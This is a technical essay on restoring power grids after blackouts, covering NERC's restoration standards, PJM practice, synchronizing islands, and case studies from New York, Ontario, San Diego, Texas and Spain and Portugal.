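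The island may not be able to carry 300 MW of load safely, even with 300 MW synchronized. PJM's manual bars operators from loading a unit beyond what the remaining units could cover if it tripped. The turbine can pick up 25 MW if the steam unit trips, and the steam unit can pick up 10 MW if the turbine trips, so the rule, followed strictly, would limit this island to 35 MW of load. Feeders with underfrequency relays can supply up to half of the cover, which would double the limit to 70 MW, but PJM wants operators to leave those feeders until later. The steam unit alone may need more than 35 MW to run steadily. An island of two machines can hardly obey the rule, so its operator has to decide how long to run with the risk that one trip will black it out again.

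### Power from a live neighbour

An operator whose neighbours still have power can rebuild from the edge inwards. PJM calls this a top-down strategy, and it calls building outward from blackstart units a bottom-up strategy. PJM may use either or both at once. According to PJM's 2020 course, the companies that lost power in the Southwest in September 2011 could draw on their own or neighbouring systems and did not need their blackstart plans.

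| | Building outward from blackstart units | Importing from a live neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The island's own few generators must hold it | The neighbour's much larger grid holds it |
| Load blocks | Limited to a few megawatts at first | Limited mainly by voltage and line capacity |
| Depends on | The blackstart units starting and having fuel | An intact tie line, and a neighbour with power to spare |
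| Reach | Several islands can grow at once, near the plants that need power | Restoration spreads from the border, perhaps far from those plants |
| Main risk | A small island collapses | The import drags down the neighbour |

Importing power is the easier way to restore load where it is possible. PJM wants operators to explore any opportunity to connect to the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the eastern half of the continent, as soon as possible. Companies connected to it no longer have to calculate the reserve that limited the two-machine island to 35 MW. But PJM also learned from the 2003 blackout that its plan should work without any help, so that its restoration does not cause neighbouring systems to separate as well. Operators can still use help if it is available, but a plan that depended on it would be useless if the neighbouring systems had also lost power.

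The choice also affects whether EOP-005-3 applies. R1 requires the TOP to implement its plan when the use of Blackstart Resources "is required to restore the shutdown area". If a neighbour offers power over an intact line within half an hour, blackstart units are arguably not required. An operator might start them anyway in case the line fails. The standard does not specify whether the TOP must then implement its plan.

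### What the plan fixes and what it leaves open

R1 requires the plan to have nine parts. NERC uses different nouns for these parts, and the noun largely determines how much the operator can still decide.

| Part | Content | Fixed beforehand | Left to the night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Strategies, coordinated with the RC's | The general approach and priorities | Which strategy suits the damage |
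| 1.2 | Off-site power for nuclear plants | The agreements and the plants' priority | Which path is intact, and what waits |
| 1.3 | Procedures for reconnecting with other TOPs | The steps to follow | When both sides are ready |
| 1.4 | Identification of each Blackstart Resource | Name, location, capacity and type | Whether it starts |
| 1.5 | Identification of cranking paths and initial switching | The route and the first breakers to operate | What to do if the route is damaged |
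| 1.6 | Identification of voltage and frequency limits | The numbers | How close to them to run |
| 1.7 | Processes for reconnecting areas within the TOP's system | The options | Which areas to join, and when |
| 1.8 | Processes for restoring the loads that restoration needs | The kinds of load, and perhaps a list | Which feeder is next, and how large |
| 1.9 | Processes for returning operations to the Balancing Authority | The RC's criteria | Whether the island meets them |

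Parts 1.4 to 1.6 consist of facts and numbers that an engineer can work out in advance. Part 1.5 comes closest to a script, but it covers only the switching between a Blackstart Resource and the units it will start. After that, the plan relies mostly on operating processes, which by definition contain options.

Part 1.8 covers only the loads needed to restore the system, such as power for substations and for units that must restart, and load that steadies the generators. A hospital qualifies only if supplying its feeder helps restore the system. A TOP may add a list of hospitals and water plants, and many probably do, but R1 does not require one.

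Planners can make some of these decisions in advance. PJM's critical load includes start-up power for units that can restart within four hours, off-site power for nuclear plants and power for the gas system's electric compressors. PJM requires blackstart capacity equal to 110 per cent of that load and normally allocates at least two blackstart units to each company's zone. To settle the disagreement between the two operators, a plan might, for example, require a turbine load of 30 MW and ten minutes of steady frequency before an operator sends out cranking power. This rule would make the decision faster and more consistent, but it would sometimes be wrong, for instance when the steam plant has only 15 minutes of heat left.

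### When the choice of the next load becomes free

The TOP's duty under R1 to carry out its plan ends once frequency and voltage control no longer dictate "the choice of the next Load". The description makes sense because the operator can then pick feeders for the sake of the people they serve, rather than to suit the generators. But whether the TOP has reached that point depends on the operator's reasons for choosing a load, which no instrument displays.

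At 300 MW, the two operators would disagree about whether they had reached the endpoint, even though their islands are identical. The operator who connects nearby homes to steady the steam unit is choosing load to control the island, and so has not reached it. The operator who reconnects the hospital is choosing for another reason, which suggests that the endpoint has arrived. The sounder reading is that the endpoint comes when the island no longer constrains the choice of load, whatever the operator prefers. Neither operator has reached it by that reading, because the steam unit still needs load.

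A planner can use this reading to set a threshold for frequency. If the largest feeder in the area normally carries 10 MW, and cold load doubles that, the operator needs 400 MW synchronized before every feeder is no more than 5 per cent of the synchronized total. From that point, the plan could treat frequency as no longer decisive, provided that enough units are running to cover the loss of any one.

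Voltage can constrain the choice for longer. If no detailed study exists, PJM's manual calls for at least 20 MW of nearby load for each mile of 500-kilovolt line in service, to absorb the reactive power the line produces. For a 30-mile line, the operator would have to pick up 600 MW nearby. With a detailed study, the minimum falls to 3 MW a mile, or 90 MW for the same line, along with equipment that can absorb 90 megavars. A TOP that has done the study can therefore energize the line, and probably reach the endpoint, much sooner.

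A system that has reached the endpoint can also fall back from it. If a 200 MW unit trips on a 400 MW island, the largest permissible feeder falls from 10 MW to 5 MW, and frequency again limits what the operator can connect. R1 does not address this case or require anyone to announce that the endpoint has been reached. The TOP should log the time and the reason, because an auditor may later want to know when the TOP's duty to follow the plan ended.

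Returning operations to the Balancing Authority under Part 1.9 is a separate step that may come earlier or later. PJM resumes that role for an island connected to the Eastern Interconnection when it has accurate data on the island's frequency and tie-line flows. PJM can have that data while the island's operators are still choosing feeders to control voltage.

### When the plan does not work

A plan assumes that particular units will start and particular lines will be intact. In South Australia in 2016, the contracted blackstart units did not work as designed, although operators had tested them within the year. In EOP-005-2, the previous version of the standard, R7 required a TOP to implement its plan after a blackout that called for Blackstart Resources. If the plan "cannot be executed as expected", the TOP was to use its "restoration strategies to facilitate restoration". FERC's order approving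 that version, published in the Federal Register as *System Restoration Reliability Standards* (2011), describes R7 and R8 as giving guidance on following the plan "or making needed adjustments".

EOP-005-3 dropped R7. In its petition to FERC, NERC (2017) explained that the new R1, which requires TOPs to "develop and implement" a plan, made R7 redundant, as a panel of independent experts had also concluded. NERC did not intend the deletion to reduce TOPs' ability to adapt, and said they could still deviate from a plan they could not carry out as expected, so long as their strategies under Part 1.1 provided for it.

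The redundancy argument works for the sentence about implementing the plan, because R1 now contains that duty, but not for the sentence about falling back on strategies. R1 doesn't mention a plan that fails, and Part 1.1 requires only that the strategies be coordinated with the RC's. EOP-005-2 contained both R7 and a nearly identical Part 1.1. If Part 1.1 had already let operators deviate from the plan, the sentence about strategies in R7 would have added nothing.

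Under the old R7, a TOP whose plan failed had to use its strategies, whatever they contained. As NERC explains the new text, a TOP may depart from its plan only if its strategies provide for doing so. A TOP whose strategies describe only building outward from three named units therefore has no clear permission to do anything else if all three fail.

The present wording is reasonable because the strategies are part of the plan, so an operator who turns to a fallback strategy is still implementing the plan and needs no separate permission. This reading matches NERC's explanation, and an auditor would probably accept it. But the explanation is in a petition, not in the standard, and an operator who reads only R1 finds an instruction to implement an approved plan. Failing to implement the applicable parts of R1 is a "Severe" violation under NERC's severity levels, which could make a cautious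 operator lose time on a cranking path that no longer works.

Under PJM's manual, if actual conditions do not match those studied, PJM's operator must "use professional judgment to modify" the plan. If the plan cannot be completed, PJM develops alternative steps, and the local transmission owners must coordinate any departure from their published plans with PJM. The manual also lets an owner whose area is cut off from its neighbours reconnect or cut load in whatever way and at whatever speed it thinks reasonable. These rules are consistent if the owner may choose which feeders to connect and how fast, but must call PJM to change the blackstart unit or cranking path. The manual does not make this distinction, and the owner may be unable to reach PJM by telephone after a blackout.

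Elsewhere, a TOP can get much the same protection by asking its RC for an instruction to change course, since it generally has to comply with such an instruction. It is safer to write the fallbacks into the strategies beforehand: which unit to try if the first does not start within a set time, which path to use if the usual one is damaged, when to turn to a neighbour's power, and what the operator may do alone if nobody answers. The RC would then approve these fallbacks with the rest of the plan, and the operator would not have to rely on a petition from 2017.

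## Reconnecting islands under the reliability coordinator

After a large blackout, several islands may grow at once, each around its own generators. Joining two of them lets each draw on the other's reserves, but an operator has to close a breaker between two live grids, and closing it at the wrong moment can black out both. EOP-006-3 leaves the conditions for joining islands to the RC's restoration plan. Earlier versions also required the RC to take part in each decision.

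### Closing a breaker between two live grids

Resynchronization means matching voltage, frequency and phase angle on the two sides of an open breaker and then closing it. The phase angle is how far one side's voltage is ahead of the other's within the 360-degree cycle. If the frequencies differ, the angle changes by 360 degrees per second for each hertz of difference. At a difference of 0.1 hertz, it changes by 36 degrees a second and goes through a full cycle in 10 seconds. An operator who accepts 10 degrees either side of a match then has a window of 0.56 seconds.

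| Frequency difference | Full circle | Time within 10 degrees of a match | Change in angle during a one-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 Hz | 5 s | 0.28 s | 72° |
| 0.1 Hz | 10 s | 0.56 s | 36° |
| 0.05 Hz | 20 s | 1.1 s | 18° |
| 0.02 Hz | 50 s | 2.8 s | 7° |

Because of this delay, an operator at a distant desk cannot time the closing by eye. If a remote command takes one second to close the breaker and the frequencies differ by 0.1 hertz, an order given when the islands are exactly in phase closes the breaker 36 degrees out of phase. Utilities therefore rely on a person at the substation with a synchroscope, a dial whose pointer shows the phase angle, or on relays that block closing outside set limits. Operators first bring the two frequencies close together but not exactly equal, because at equal frequencies an angle of 40 degrees would stay at 40.

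The smaller island's frequency is easier to adjust. With the 5 per cent droop used earlier, a 10 MW change in generation moves the frequency of a 300 MW island by 0.1 hertz, while a 600 MW island needs a 20 MW change for the same effect.

Suppose the 300 MW island joins a much larger grid over a path that could carry at most 1,000 MW, counting the island's own generators as part of the path. The initial surge of power is that maximum times the sine of the angle across the breaker. It is about 174 MW at 10 degrees, 500 MW at 30 degrees, and 866 MW at 60 degrees, which is almost three times the island's capacity. The power then oscillates and dies away within seconds if the two sides stay synchronized. A large enough surge trips the line or the generators, and the island goes dark again. Near 180 degrees, the voltage across the breaker is about twice normal, and the current can exceed that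 of a short circuit and damage generator windings and shafts.

A voltage mismatch mainly causes reactive power to flow across the tie. On the same path, a 5 per cent difference would move about 50 megavars, as much as four of the 40-mile lines in PJM's example produce.

Once the breaker has closed, the operators on each side must agree who controls frequency. If frequency on a joined 900 MW island falls by 0.1 hertz, correcting it takes about 30 MW. If both operators add 30 MW, frequency ends up 0.1 hertz too high. Usually one operator holds frequency and the other holds the flow on the tie at an agreed value. PJM teaches trainee operators this coordination and the criteria for synchronizing two islands.

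### What the RC's plan must contain

The RC's plan can take effect even if every customer still has power, because the separation of two neighbouring RC areas is enough to trigger it. The plan can end once the area is reconnected to all its neighbours, but NERC does not specify how many lines that requires, so a single weak tie to each neighbour would satisfy the wording. If one neighbour stays dark for days, the plan remains in effect even if the area has otherwise recovered.

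| Part of R1 | What the plan must contain | What the RC has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | A high-level strategy, with minimum criteria for meeting the plan's objectives | How much must be working before those objectives are met |
| 1.2 | Criteria and conditions for reconnecting with TOPs inside and outside the area, and with other RCs | Limits on voltage, frequency and angle, and how steady an island must be |
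| 1.3 | Reporting requirements within the area | What to report, and how often |
| 1.4 | Criteria for sharing information with neighbouring RCs and with the area's TOPs and BAs | Who needs to know what |
| 1.5 | The RC as primary contact for information on the restoration | Very little |
| 1.6 | Criteria for transferring operations and authority back to the BA | When a BA is ready |

Part 1.2 contains no numbers. The previous version, EOP-006-2, also required "Operating Processes for restoring the Interconnection", which NERC removed as redundant with the criteria. But the criteria cover when operators may reconnect, not how, so an RC can now comply with a plan that lists the conditions for closing a tie but not the steps.

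Part 1.6 covers "operations and authority", while the matching part of EOP-005-3 now covers only "operations". In its 2017 petition, NERC explained that a TOP takes no authority from the BA during restoration. The RC takes operational authority, assigns tasks to the other entities, and gradually returns operations to them as they become ready.

The RC therefore decides when to hand balancing back to the BA, and can do so in stages. Reasonable criteria would be that the BA can see the island's frequency and tie flows, controls enough generation to follow load, and can cover the loss of the largest unit. PJM's test for an island connected to the Eastern Interconnection, described earlier, covers only the data, which makes sense because the larger grid supplies the rest. That test would be too weak for an isolated island, because the BA could take over balancing without the generation to maintain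 it. If the RC waits too long, its operators must direct generation in every island while also deciding which islands to join.

### How the duty to authorize a closing disappeared

| Version | Took effect | RC's duty on resynchronization |
|---|---|---|
| EOP-006-0 | April 2005 | "approve, communicate, and coordinate" it for major islands |
| EOP-006-1 | January 2007 | The same |
| EOP-006-2 | July 2013 | "coordinate or authorize" it where islands cross a boundary between TOPs or RCs |
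| EOP-006-3 | April 2019 | No separate duty |

In its first version, NERC explained that the RC's approval was meant to avoid placing a "Burden" on adjacent areas. The second version, NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2006), kept the duty and classed a breach as Level 4, the most serious form of non-compliance.

EOP-006-2 was already looser. The word "or" let an RC coordinate a closing without authorizing it, and the rule no longer covered two large islands inside one TOP's system. But NERC still rated a breach "Severe" and asked for evidence of the RC's part in each resynchronization, such as voice recordings or operator logs. R8 of the companion standard, EOP-005-2, required TOPs to have the RC's permission.

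In NERC's *Standards Independent Experts Review Project* (2013), five industry experts hired to assess the quality of NERC's standards recommended retiring R7 of EOP-006-2, the general duty to coordinate a restoration, and R8, the duty on resynchronization. NERC's *Periodic Review of EOP-006-2* (2015), by nine specialists from utilities, generating companies and grid operators, declined to recommend retirement and instead suggested rewording both requirements so that RCs would have to "develop, maintain and implement" their plans. A redline from July of that year, by NERC (2015), would have moved both duties into R1 as Parts 1.7 and 1.8.

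The drafting team later sided with the experts. By the final ballot in December 2016, NERC had removed the resynchronization requirement and its accompanying evidence. Its petition adopted the panel's description of the two requirements as "a logical action that does not require a standard". NERC also argued that the new duty to "develop and implement" a plan included both, and that a pending definition of "Reliability Coordinator" covered the same tasks.

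Three parties commented on FERC's proposed rule, and none opposed it. *Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards* (2018), the order that approved the new versions, discusses event reporting at some length but does not mention resynchronization.

### What the RC's general authority covers

To justify retiring the TOP's duty to get permission, NERC cited IRO-001-1.1, which gave RCs "clear decision-making authority to act and to direct actions". IRO-001-4, which has since replaced it, requires RCs to act. Under its text in NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2015), each RC "shall act to address the reliability of its Reliability Coordinator Area", either directly or by issuing Operating Instructions. TOPs must follow these instructions, subject to the exceptions described earlier.

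An RC can therefore order or forbid a closing. But it has to know that a closing is about to happen, and neither version of IRO-001 requires a TOP to ask first.

Part 1.3 of EOP-005-3 fills most of that gap. It requires a TOP's plan to include procedures for restoring connections with other TOPs "under the direction of" its RC, and R1 requires the TOP to implement the plan. A TOP that closed a tie to its neighbour without the RC's direction would therefore probably violate R1. In its petition, NERC relied instead on Part 1.1, which covers strategies, while conceding that it "does not expressly call for such resynchronization". EOP-005-2 had a nearly identical Part 1.3 alongside the separate duty in R8, so its drafters evidently did not think the plan's contents were enough.

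The change does give operators useful flexibility. Telephone lines may fail after a blackout, and an RC with a dozen islands to follow may not answer quickly. An RC's plan can now let a TOP close certain ties under stated conditions if the TOP cannot reach the RC for, say, 30 minutes. Under EOP-006-2, the RC would have had to argue that this advance permission counted as authorization.

On the other hand, an auditor now has less to check. The RC must still show that it implemented its plan, but if the plan says only that the RC will support reconnection, almost any conduct complies. The panel's argument would also justify removing most other emergency requirements, since most of what operators do in an emergency is logical. A written requirement to check with the RC is useful because a weak island gains a lot from closing a tie, while its stronger neighbour takes on most of the risk. The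 RC is usually the only party that can see both sides, so a five-minute call is worth the delay.

The explicit duty was therefore worth keeping, though its loss does little harm where a plan names who authorizes each closing. An RC can restore the old rule for its own area with one sentence under Part 1.2.

### What operators still have to judge

Neither restoration standard defines a stable island. PJM's 2020 course teaches operators criteria for recognizing one, and the RC has to decide how strict to be. Suppose the steam unit on the 300 MW island trips while producing 60 MW. If the island were still separate, frequency would have to fall by 1.8 hertz for the 100 MW turbine to pick up the load, and the turbine would probably trip first. If the island had already joined a neighbouring 600 MW island, frequency across both would settle only about 0.26 hertz lower.

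Requiring a small island to cover the loss of its largest unit before it joins would therefore be circular, because it gets that cover by joining. Steady frequency is a better test. If the island's frequency varies by 0.2 hertz, the window for closing the breaker shrinks to about a quarter of a second and is hard to predict. An RC might ask the island to stay within 0.05 hertz of its neighbour's frequency for ten minutes.

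The choice of the first tie depends partly on which substations have synchronizing equipment and someone to operate it. The choice also affects how soon a second tie can close. Once the islands have joined, they share one frequency, but power flowing over the first tie keeps a phase angle difference between its two ends. On a tie with a maximum of 400 MW, a flow of 200 MW means an angle of 30 degrees. If the angle across the second tie is about the same and its relay allows only 10 degrees, operators must first cut the flow to about 70 MW by shifting generation from one side to the other. A strong first tie avoids much of this work and makes the islands less likely to separate again if it is the only tie for an hour.

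Operators may also have to choose between joining another island now and waiting for the main grid to reach them. Suppose the main grid is three hours away, and joining the 600 MW island now would let operators restore 60 MW more load in the meantime, a gain of 180 MWh. A failed closing might black out both islands, which together serve 400 MW, for four hours, a loss of 1,600 MWh. Because the gain comes only if the closing succeeds, joining is worthwhile unless the chance of such a failure exceeds about 10 per cent. The chance should easily be lower than that with working relays and steady frequency, but not if one island has already collapsed twice that night. One advantage of waiting is that the main grid holds its frequency close to 60 Hz, so operators need to adjust only the island's.

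When the tie crosses a boundary between two RCs, they may disagree. Under R4 of EOP-006-3, an RC must notify its neighbour in writing of any conflict between their plans within 60 days of receiving the neighbour's plan, and the conflict "shall be resolved" within 30 days of the notice. NERC does not specify which RC must change its plan, and its severity table covers conflicts resolved late but not those never resolved.

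During restoration, IRO-001-4 obliges a TOP to follow only its own RC. A tie line normally has a breaker at each end, so either RC can keep the line open and neither can make the other close it. The line therefore stays open if either RC is unwilling to close it, although the stated purpose of EOP-006-3 puts priority on "restoring the Interconnection". Two RCs can avoid this by agreeing terms beforehand, for example that either will accept an island that has held steady for ten minutes, provided the flow stays below 50 MW. In PJM's case, such terms could go in the manual's attachment on coordinating restoration plans with neighbours inside and outside its area.

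## How operators restored large blackouts

A restoration plan has to cover the case in which the whole grid has no power and only Blackstart Resources can restart it. But when large parts of North America lost power in 2003 and 2011, operators nearly always had a live source of power to build from, and most of their hard decisions were about how to use it.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load in eight states and Ontario (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *Interim Report*, 2003). *No Light in August* (Allen, Stuart and Wiedman, 2014) traces it to three high-voltage lines in northeastern Ohio that touched overgrown trees within 40 minutes of one another. The United States had no mandatory reliability standards at the time, so operators in New York and Ontario worked from plans that their own rules and agreements required.

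### New York: an island that survived

The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs New York's grid, was serving about 28,700 MW just before the collapse and 5,716 MW ten minutes later. According to NYISO's *Blackout August 14, 2003 Final Report* (2005), the state's grid split in two. The eastern part, including New York City and Long Island, had lost power by about 4:20 p.m. An island in the west and north stayed energized by hydroelectric plants along the Canadian border, some thermal plants and a direct-current link from Quebec.

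NYISO's plan relied on blackstart units at Niagara, St. Lawrence and Gilboa. Niagara and St. Lawrence never stopped running. NYISO ordered Gilboa to start at 4:27 p.m., and its units started as planned, but their operators could not connect them because the voltages at the two ends of the outgoing line were too far apart. A faulty synchroscope added to the delay until an operator switched to a backup. Gilboa joined the grid only after 7:05, and by then the surviving island had reconnected to PJM.

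In the first minutes, some power plant operators had shut down units by hand because the boilers or fuel systems were becoming unstable. This removed generation from an island that might soon need it, but NYISO credits the early shutdowns with letting several of those units restart quickly.

The island's frequency varied widely, and NYISO gave top priority to joining PJM at Ramapo, a 500-kilovolt substation near the New Jersey border. At 6:01 p.m. it ordered the utility Niagara Mohawk to cut 300 MW, because some customers had come back before there was generation to serve them. The first attempt to close the tie, at 6:02, failed because the two frequencies were too far apart. The load cut is very unlikely to have taken effect in one minute, so waiting a little longer might have helped.

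At 6:52 p.m. the grids joined without anyone noticing. Automatic reclosing equipment at South Ripley, near Lake Erie, was still operating, and it closed a 230-kilovolt line to PJM once a relay detected that the two sides matched closely enough. Fourteen minutes later NYISO told Con Edison, New York City's utility, to close the tie at Ramapo by hand. The technician there saw the synchroscope pointing to twelve o'clock, probably because the grids were already connected.

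No harm followed, but for those 14 minutes the operators believed they were controlling an island's frequency. Any generation they added or removed would mainly have changed the flow on the South Ripley line, and a large enough change could have tripped the line. A plan can prevent this confusion by specifying whether automatic reclosing on ties stays in service after a blackout and who watches for reclosing.

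### New York City and Long Island

Operators then extended the live grid south along two corridors, which met just north of the city at 12:08 a.m. Con Edison had also begun taking power from PJM through New Jersey at 11 p.m. Half an hour later, the Linden power station black-started and connected to a substation that PJM's power had already energized. Con Edison wanted to join the northern and southern systems through its lower-voltage network but could not because of limits on how it could restore load. It instead joined them at 6:29 a.m. through a second supply from New Jersey, using transformers that adjust the phase angle.

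Most of New England kept its power throughout, but operators could not draw on it at first. One of the corridors into the city was live but carried too little load, which raised the voltage at the substation leading to New England. Operators had to join the two corridors before they could connect New England, which they did at 1:53 a.m.

The Long Island Power Authority restored power using Long Island's own generators. At 4:45 p.m. it told NYISO that it was completely cut off and would start its gas turbines. It built four electrical islands of several hundred megawatts each, joined them, and connected to Con Edison at 5:12 a.m., 13 hours after the collapse. NYISO attributes the steady growth of these islands to plant operators who could manually hold their units at the exact output the control room requested.

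By 8 a.m. on Friday about 64 per cent of the state's load was back, but demand was rising faster than generators were returning. At 9:33 NYISO ordered utilities to cut 300 MW of load because New York had been drawing over 500 MW more than scheduled from its neighbours for more than ten minutes, a trigger specified in its emergency manual. By 10:24 it had told the utilities to reconnect all of that load.

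NYISO did change how it shared the cut. On a conference call at 8 a.m., it agreed with the Transmission Owners to divide any ordered cut in proportion to the load each was serving at that moment. Suppose a company normally serves 40 per cent of the state's load but has only a fifth of it back, while the others have restored 90 per cent of theirs. The company would have to cut 120 of the 300 MW if shares followed normal load, but only about 39 MW if they followed current load. The change was sensible, and a plan could have included it from the start.

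By 10:30 p.m. on Friday, about 30 hours after the collapse, all the Transmission Owners had reported that every customer was connected. NYISO, judging its own work, calls the coordination outstanding. It also admits that nobody had defined or drilled the roles of the staff who supported the operators. The support staff improvised a team to plan the next steps, another to call neighbouring areas, and a second status board.

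### Ontario: failed backup power and changed routes

Ontario lost about 23,000 MW and kept about 1,200 MW, most of it in the northwest, which stayed connected to Manitoba and Minnesota. The Independent Electricity Market Operator (now IESO) reports in *August 2003 Blackout* (2004) that the province's grid had broken into five small islands. Hydro stations at Niagara and near Cornwall were still running, but they supplied 1,580 MW to New York and only 340 MW to Ontario. Taking that power back would have deepened the shortage in an island that the Ontario and New York operators both needed.

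NYISO says that island was "relatively stable" at 5 p.m., but Ontario's operator recalls a frequency so low that the island was in danger of collapse. The 300 MW cut and the failed closing at Ramapo support the Ontario account. Restoration in southern Ontario nearly stopped while operators on both sides brought the frequency under control.

That delay drained substation batteries, and some ran out before the grid reached them. About 89 minutes into the blackout, a standby generator also failed at a central control centre, and operators lost remote monitoring and control of more than half of Ontario's transmission stations. Crews had to drive out and operate the equipment by hand. Local operation sometimes disabled the relays that check whether two islands match, which could make it harder to join them.

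The operator had assigned staff to several restoration routes, which they pursued independently. When equipment trouble delayed the route from Cornwall, they redirected a second route, which ran from the Chats Falls hydro station and was meant to support the first, towards the Toronto area. They moved the Cornwall route from 230-kilovolt to 500-kilovolt lines. These changes departed from the expected routes, but the priorities stayed the same: power for nuclear sites, then for critical stations and telecommunications, then enough customer load to steady the generators.

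In other cases the written plan was right, but people did not follow it. It called for companies to open their breakers as soon as their part of the grid went dead, without waiting for a call, so that operators could energize one section at a time. More than 2,000 breakers needed opening, but some companies waited and others had nobody on duty, so operators spent time telephoning to request or confirm each opening. A maintenance crew at Great Lakes Power, a small utility in the north, isolated a generating station on its own initiative and restarted a generator before the stored pressure in its controls ran out. The utility then built three electrical islands and waited for the order to connect them.

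Telephones were a bottleneck everywhere. Companies had to report to the grid operator immediately, and their calls overwhelmed it. Restoring a route required a conference call among several companies, and because these calls were hard to set up again, people kept the lines open even when they had nothing to say.

Ontario rebuilt its basic grid in 13 hours and the rest in 26, except for the ties to Michigan. The operators on both sides chose to leave those ties disconnected until engineers had studied why the collapse had happened, and reconnected them on the evening of 17 August. The decision was cautious, but it deprived Ontario of imports it could have used while it was short of generation.

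The shortage lasted nine days because many generators could not return to service immediately. Ontario rotated outages, and its government asked customers to halve their electricity use. During the emergency, utilities had to remove Toronto's transit system and some water and sewage plants from the rotation lists.

### Michigan in 2003 and the Southwest in 2011

Michigan took longer to recover than other states, even though the western part of the state kept its power and could supply electricity to restart plants. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *Report on August 14th Blackout* (2003) gives two reasons. The blackout disabled the computerized dispatch system of Detroit Edison, the state's largest utility. Rupture disks, plates designed to fail before a generating unit suffers worse damage, also failed at four of the utility's power plants and had to be replaced.

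Companies were able to restore power after the Southwest blackout of 8 September 2011 without their blackstart plans. The blackout began with an 11-minute disturbance that cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California. According to the *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012), the whole San Diego area lost power, and some of its nearly 1.5 million customers waited up to 12 hours for it to return.

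That was less than half the time New York City took, though the size of the blackouts probably explains much of the difference. Secure the Grid (2019) reproduces a table of outages that lists 3.1 million customers for Con Edison, with full restoration after 29 hours. Both utilities therefore reconnected somewhat more than 100,000 customers an hour on average.

### The restoration that Texas nearly needed

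If ERCOT's grid had collapsed in February 2021, its operators could not have synchronized with a neighbouring grid to restore power, as New York did, because most direct-current ties of the kind that link Texas to other grids need a working grid at both ends. They would have had to rely largely on blackstart units.

The inquiry into the storm found that cold weather had disabled some blackstart units, according to Daily Energy Insider's *FERC study looks at resources needed to recover from blackouts*. One of the inquiry's recommendations led FERC, NERC and the regional bodies to study whether blackstart units in Texas would work in extreme cold. Willie Phillips, FERC's chairman at the time, urged every region to read the results.

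With nearly half of ERCOT's capacity unavailable at the worst point, a second blackstart unit might have helped little. Suppose a part of the grid has two blackstart units, the minimum PJM normally assigns to a zone, and each has a one-in-two chance of being out. If the failures were independent, both would be out a quarter of the time. But units that freeze in the same wind or share a gas pipeline tend to fail together, which raises the chance of losing both towards a half.

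Gas-fired blackstart units could also run short of gas in such a storm, because any wells and compressors that need grid power would stay off until those units started. Fuel stored on site or units in another climate zone would reduce the risk more than an extra unit of the same type at the same plant.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. In *28 April 2025 Blackout*, ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, calls it the continent's most severe blackout in over 20 years. The expert panel's final report (ENTSO-E, 2026) attributes the collapse to several interacting factors, including oscillations, weak voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators in Spain.

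The Spanish and Portuguese operators combined both methods, using hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco, according to an analysis by the German university FAU (2025). According to Power Peak Digest's summary of the panel's earlier factual report, Spain had eight blackstart islands running by 3:30 p.m., three hours after the collapse, and could begin reconnecting to the rest of Europe. Some of the first black start attempts failed, and some lines tripped repeatedly. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m., after about 12 hours, and Spain's at 4 a.m., after about 15.5 hours.

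Europe has no equivalent of North America's Reliability Coordinator (RC), which can order a neighbouring company to close or open a tie. Europe's Regional Coordination Centres support the national operators, who keep control of their own grids. Spain therefore had to agree each reconnection with France and Portugal. North American operators on either side of a boundary between two RCs are in much the same position.

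Europe has a firmer rule for investigating blackouts. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that a blackout at level 3 of the official incident scale meets the threshold for a regional investigation. The panel had 49 members, including regulators, and experts from two unaffected operators chaired it. The 2003 inquiry took place because the American president and the Canadian prime minister ordered it. The European approach makes an outside assessment of the restoration more likely, whereas New York's and Ontario's restoration reports came largely from the organisations that had done the work.

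The two systems are closer on testing. A Digital Substation article on the final report calls for mandatory blackstart tests every three years, or after significant changes to a generator's voltage control or protection. EOP-005-3 already requires a test at least every three calendar years, but requiring one after such changes would be new. Retesting would catch a unit that had passed its last test but whose new settings fail on a dead grid.

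### How often blackstart units did the main work

| Area | What stayed energized | First power | Part played by blackstart units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstate New York, 2003 | An island of about 5,700 MW | Hydro plants that never stopped | Gilboa started but joined after the tie to PJM |
| New York City, 2003 | Almost nothing | PJM and upstate New York | Linden started once the nearby grid was live |
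| Long Island, 2003 | Almost nothing | Its own gas turbines | Main source for 13 hours |
| Ontario, 2003 | Five small islands | Hydro plants that never stopped | Restarted stations extended the routes |
| San Diego area, 2011 | Neighbouring grids | Neighbouring grids | Not needed |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Grids in France and Morocco | Hydro plants and both neighbours | Shared the work with imports |

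Blackstart units supplied most of the early power only on Long Island, and part of it in Spain and Portugal. Elsewhere in New York and in Ontario, the first power came from plants that survived the collapse. NYISO had already planned to blackstart two of these, Niagara and St. Lawrence, which suggests that sites chosen for blackstart may also be good places to form an electrical island that survives.

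These few cases do not justify a plan that depends on outside help. New York and San Diego had that help because of where the grid happened to break apart, and Texas would not have had it. The cases do suggest that drills should often begin with a partial blackout, since operators are likely to face one and it poses problems that a total blackout does not, such as a weak island shared with a neighbouring system.

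### Decisions that recurred

Operators in both New York and Ontario followed the plan's priorities but changed its routes. Better planning could have settled some of their other decisions in advance.

| Decision | Where it arose | Could a plan have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to open breakers on a dead line without a call | Ontario | Yes, and it did; some companies did not comply |
| When to abandon a route or a unit that will not start | Ontario, Gilboa, Spain | Partly: it can set a time limit and a fallback, but not foresee the damage |
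| When to close the first tie to a neighbour | Ramapo, Ontario–Michigan | Partly: it can set frequency limits and a rule on automatic reclosing, but not judge an unexplained collapse |
| When to cut load that operators have just restored | New York | Mostly: NYISO's manual had a numerical trigger for Friday's cut, but the first evening's cut depended on judgment |
| How to share a cut among half-restored companies | New York | Yes: divide it by the load each is serving |
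| Which customers to exempt from rotation for several days | Ontario | Mostly: transit and water plants were foreseeable |
| Whether to shut down an unstable generating unit by hand | Upstate New York | Only the limits; the plant operator has to read the machine |
| Who plans the next step while operators carry out this one | New York | Yes: it can name the roles and drill them |

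## Optimization and machine learning for restoration sequencing

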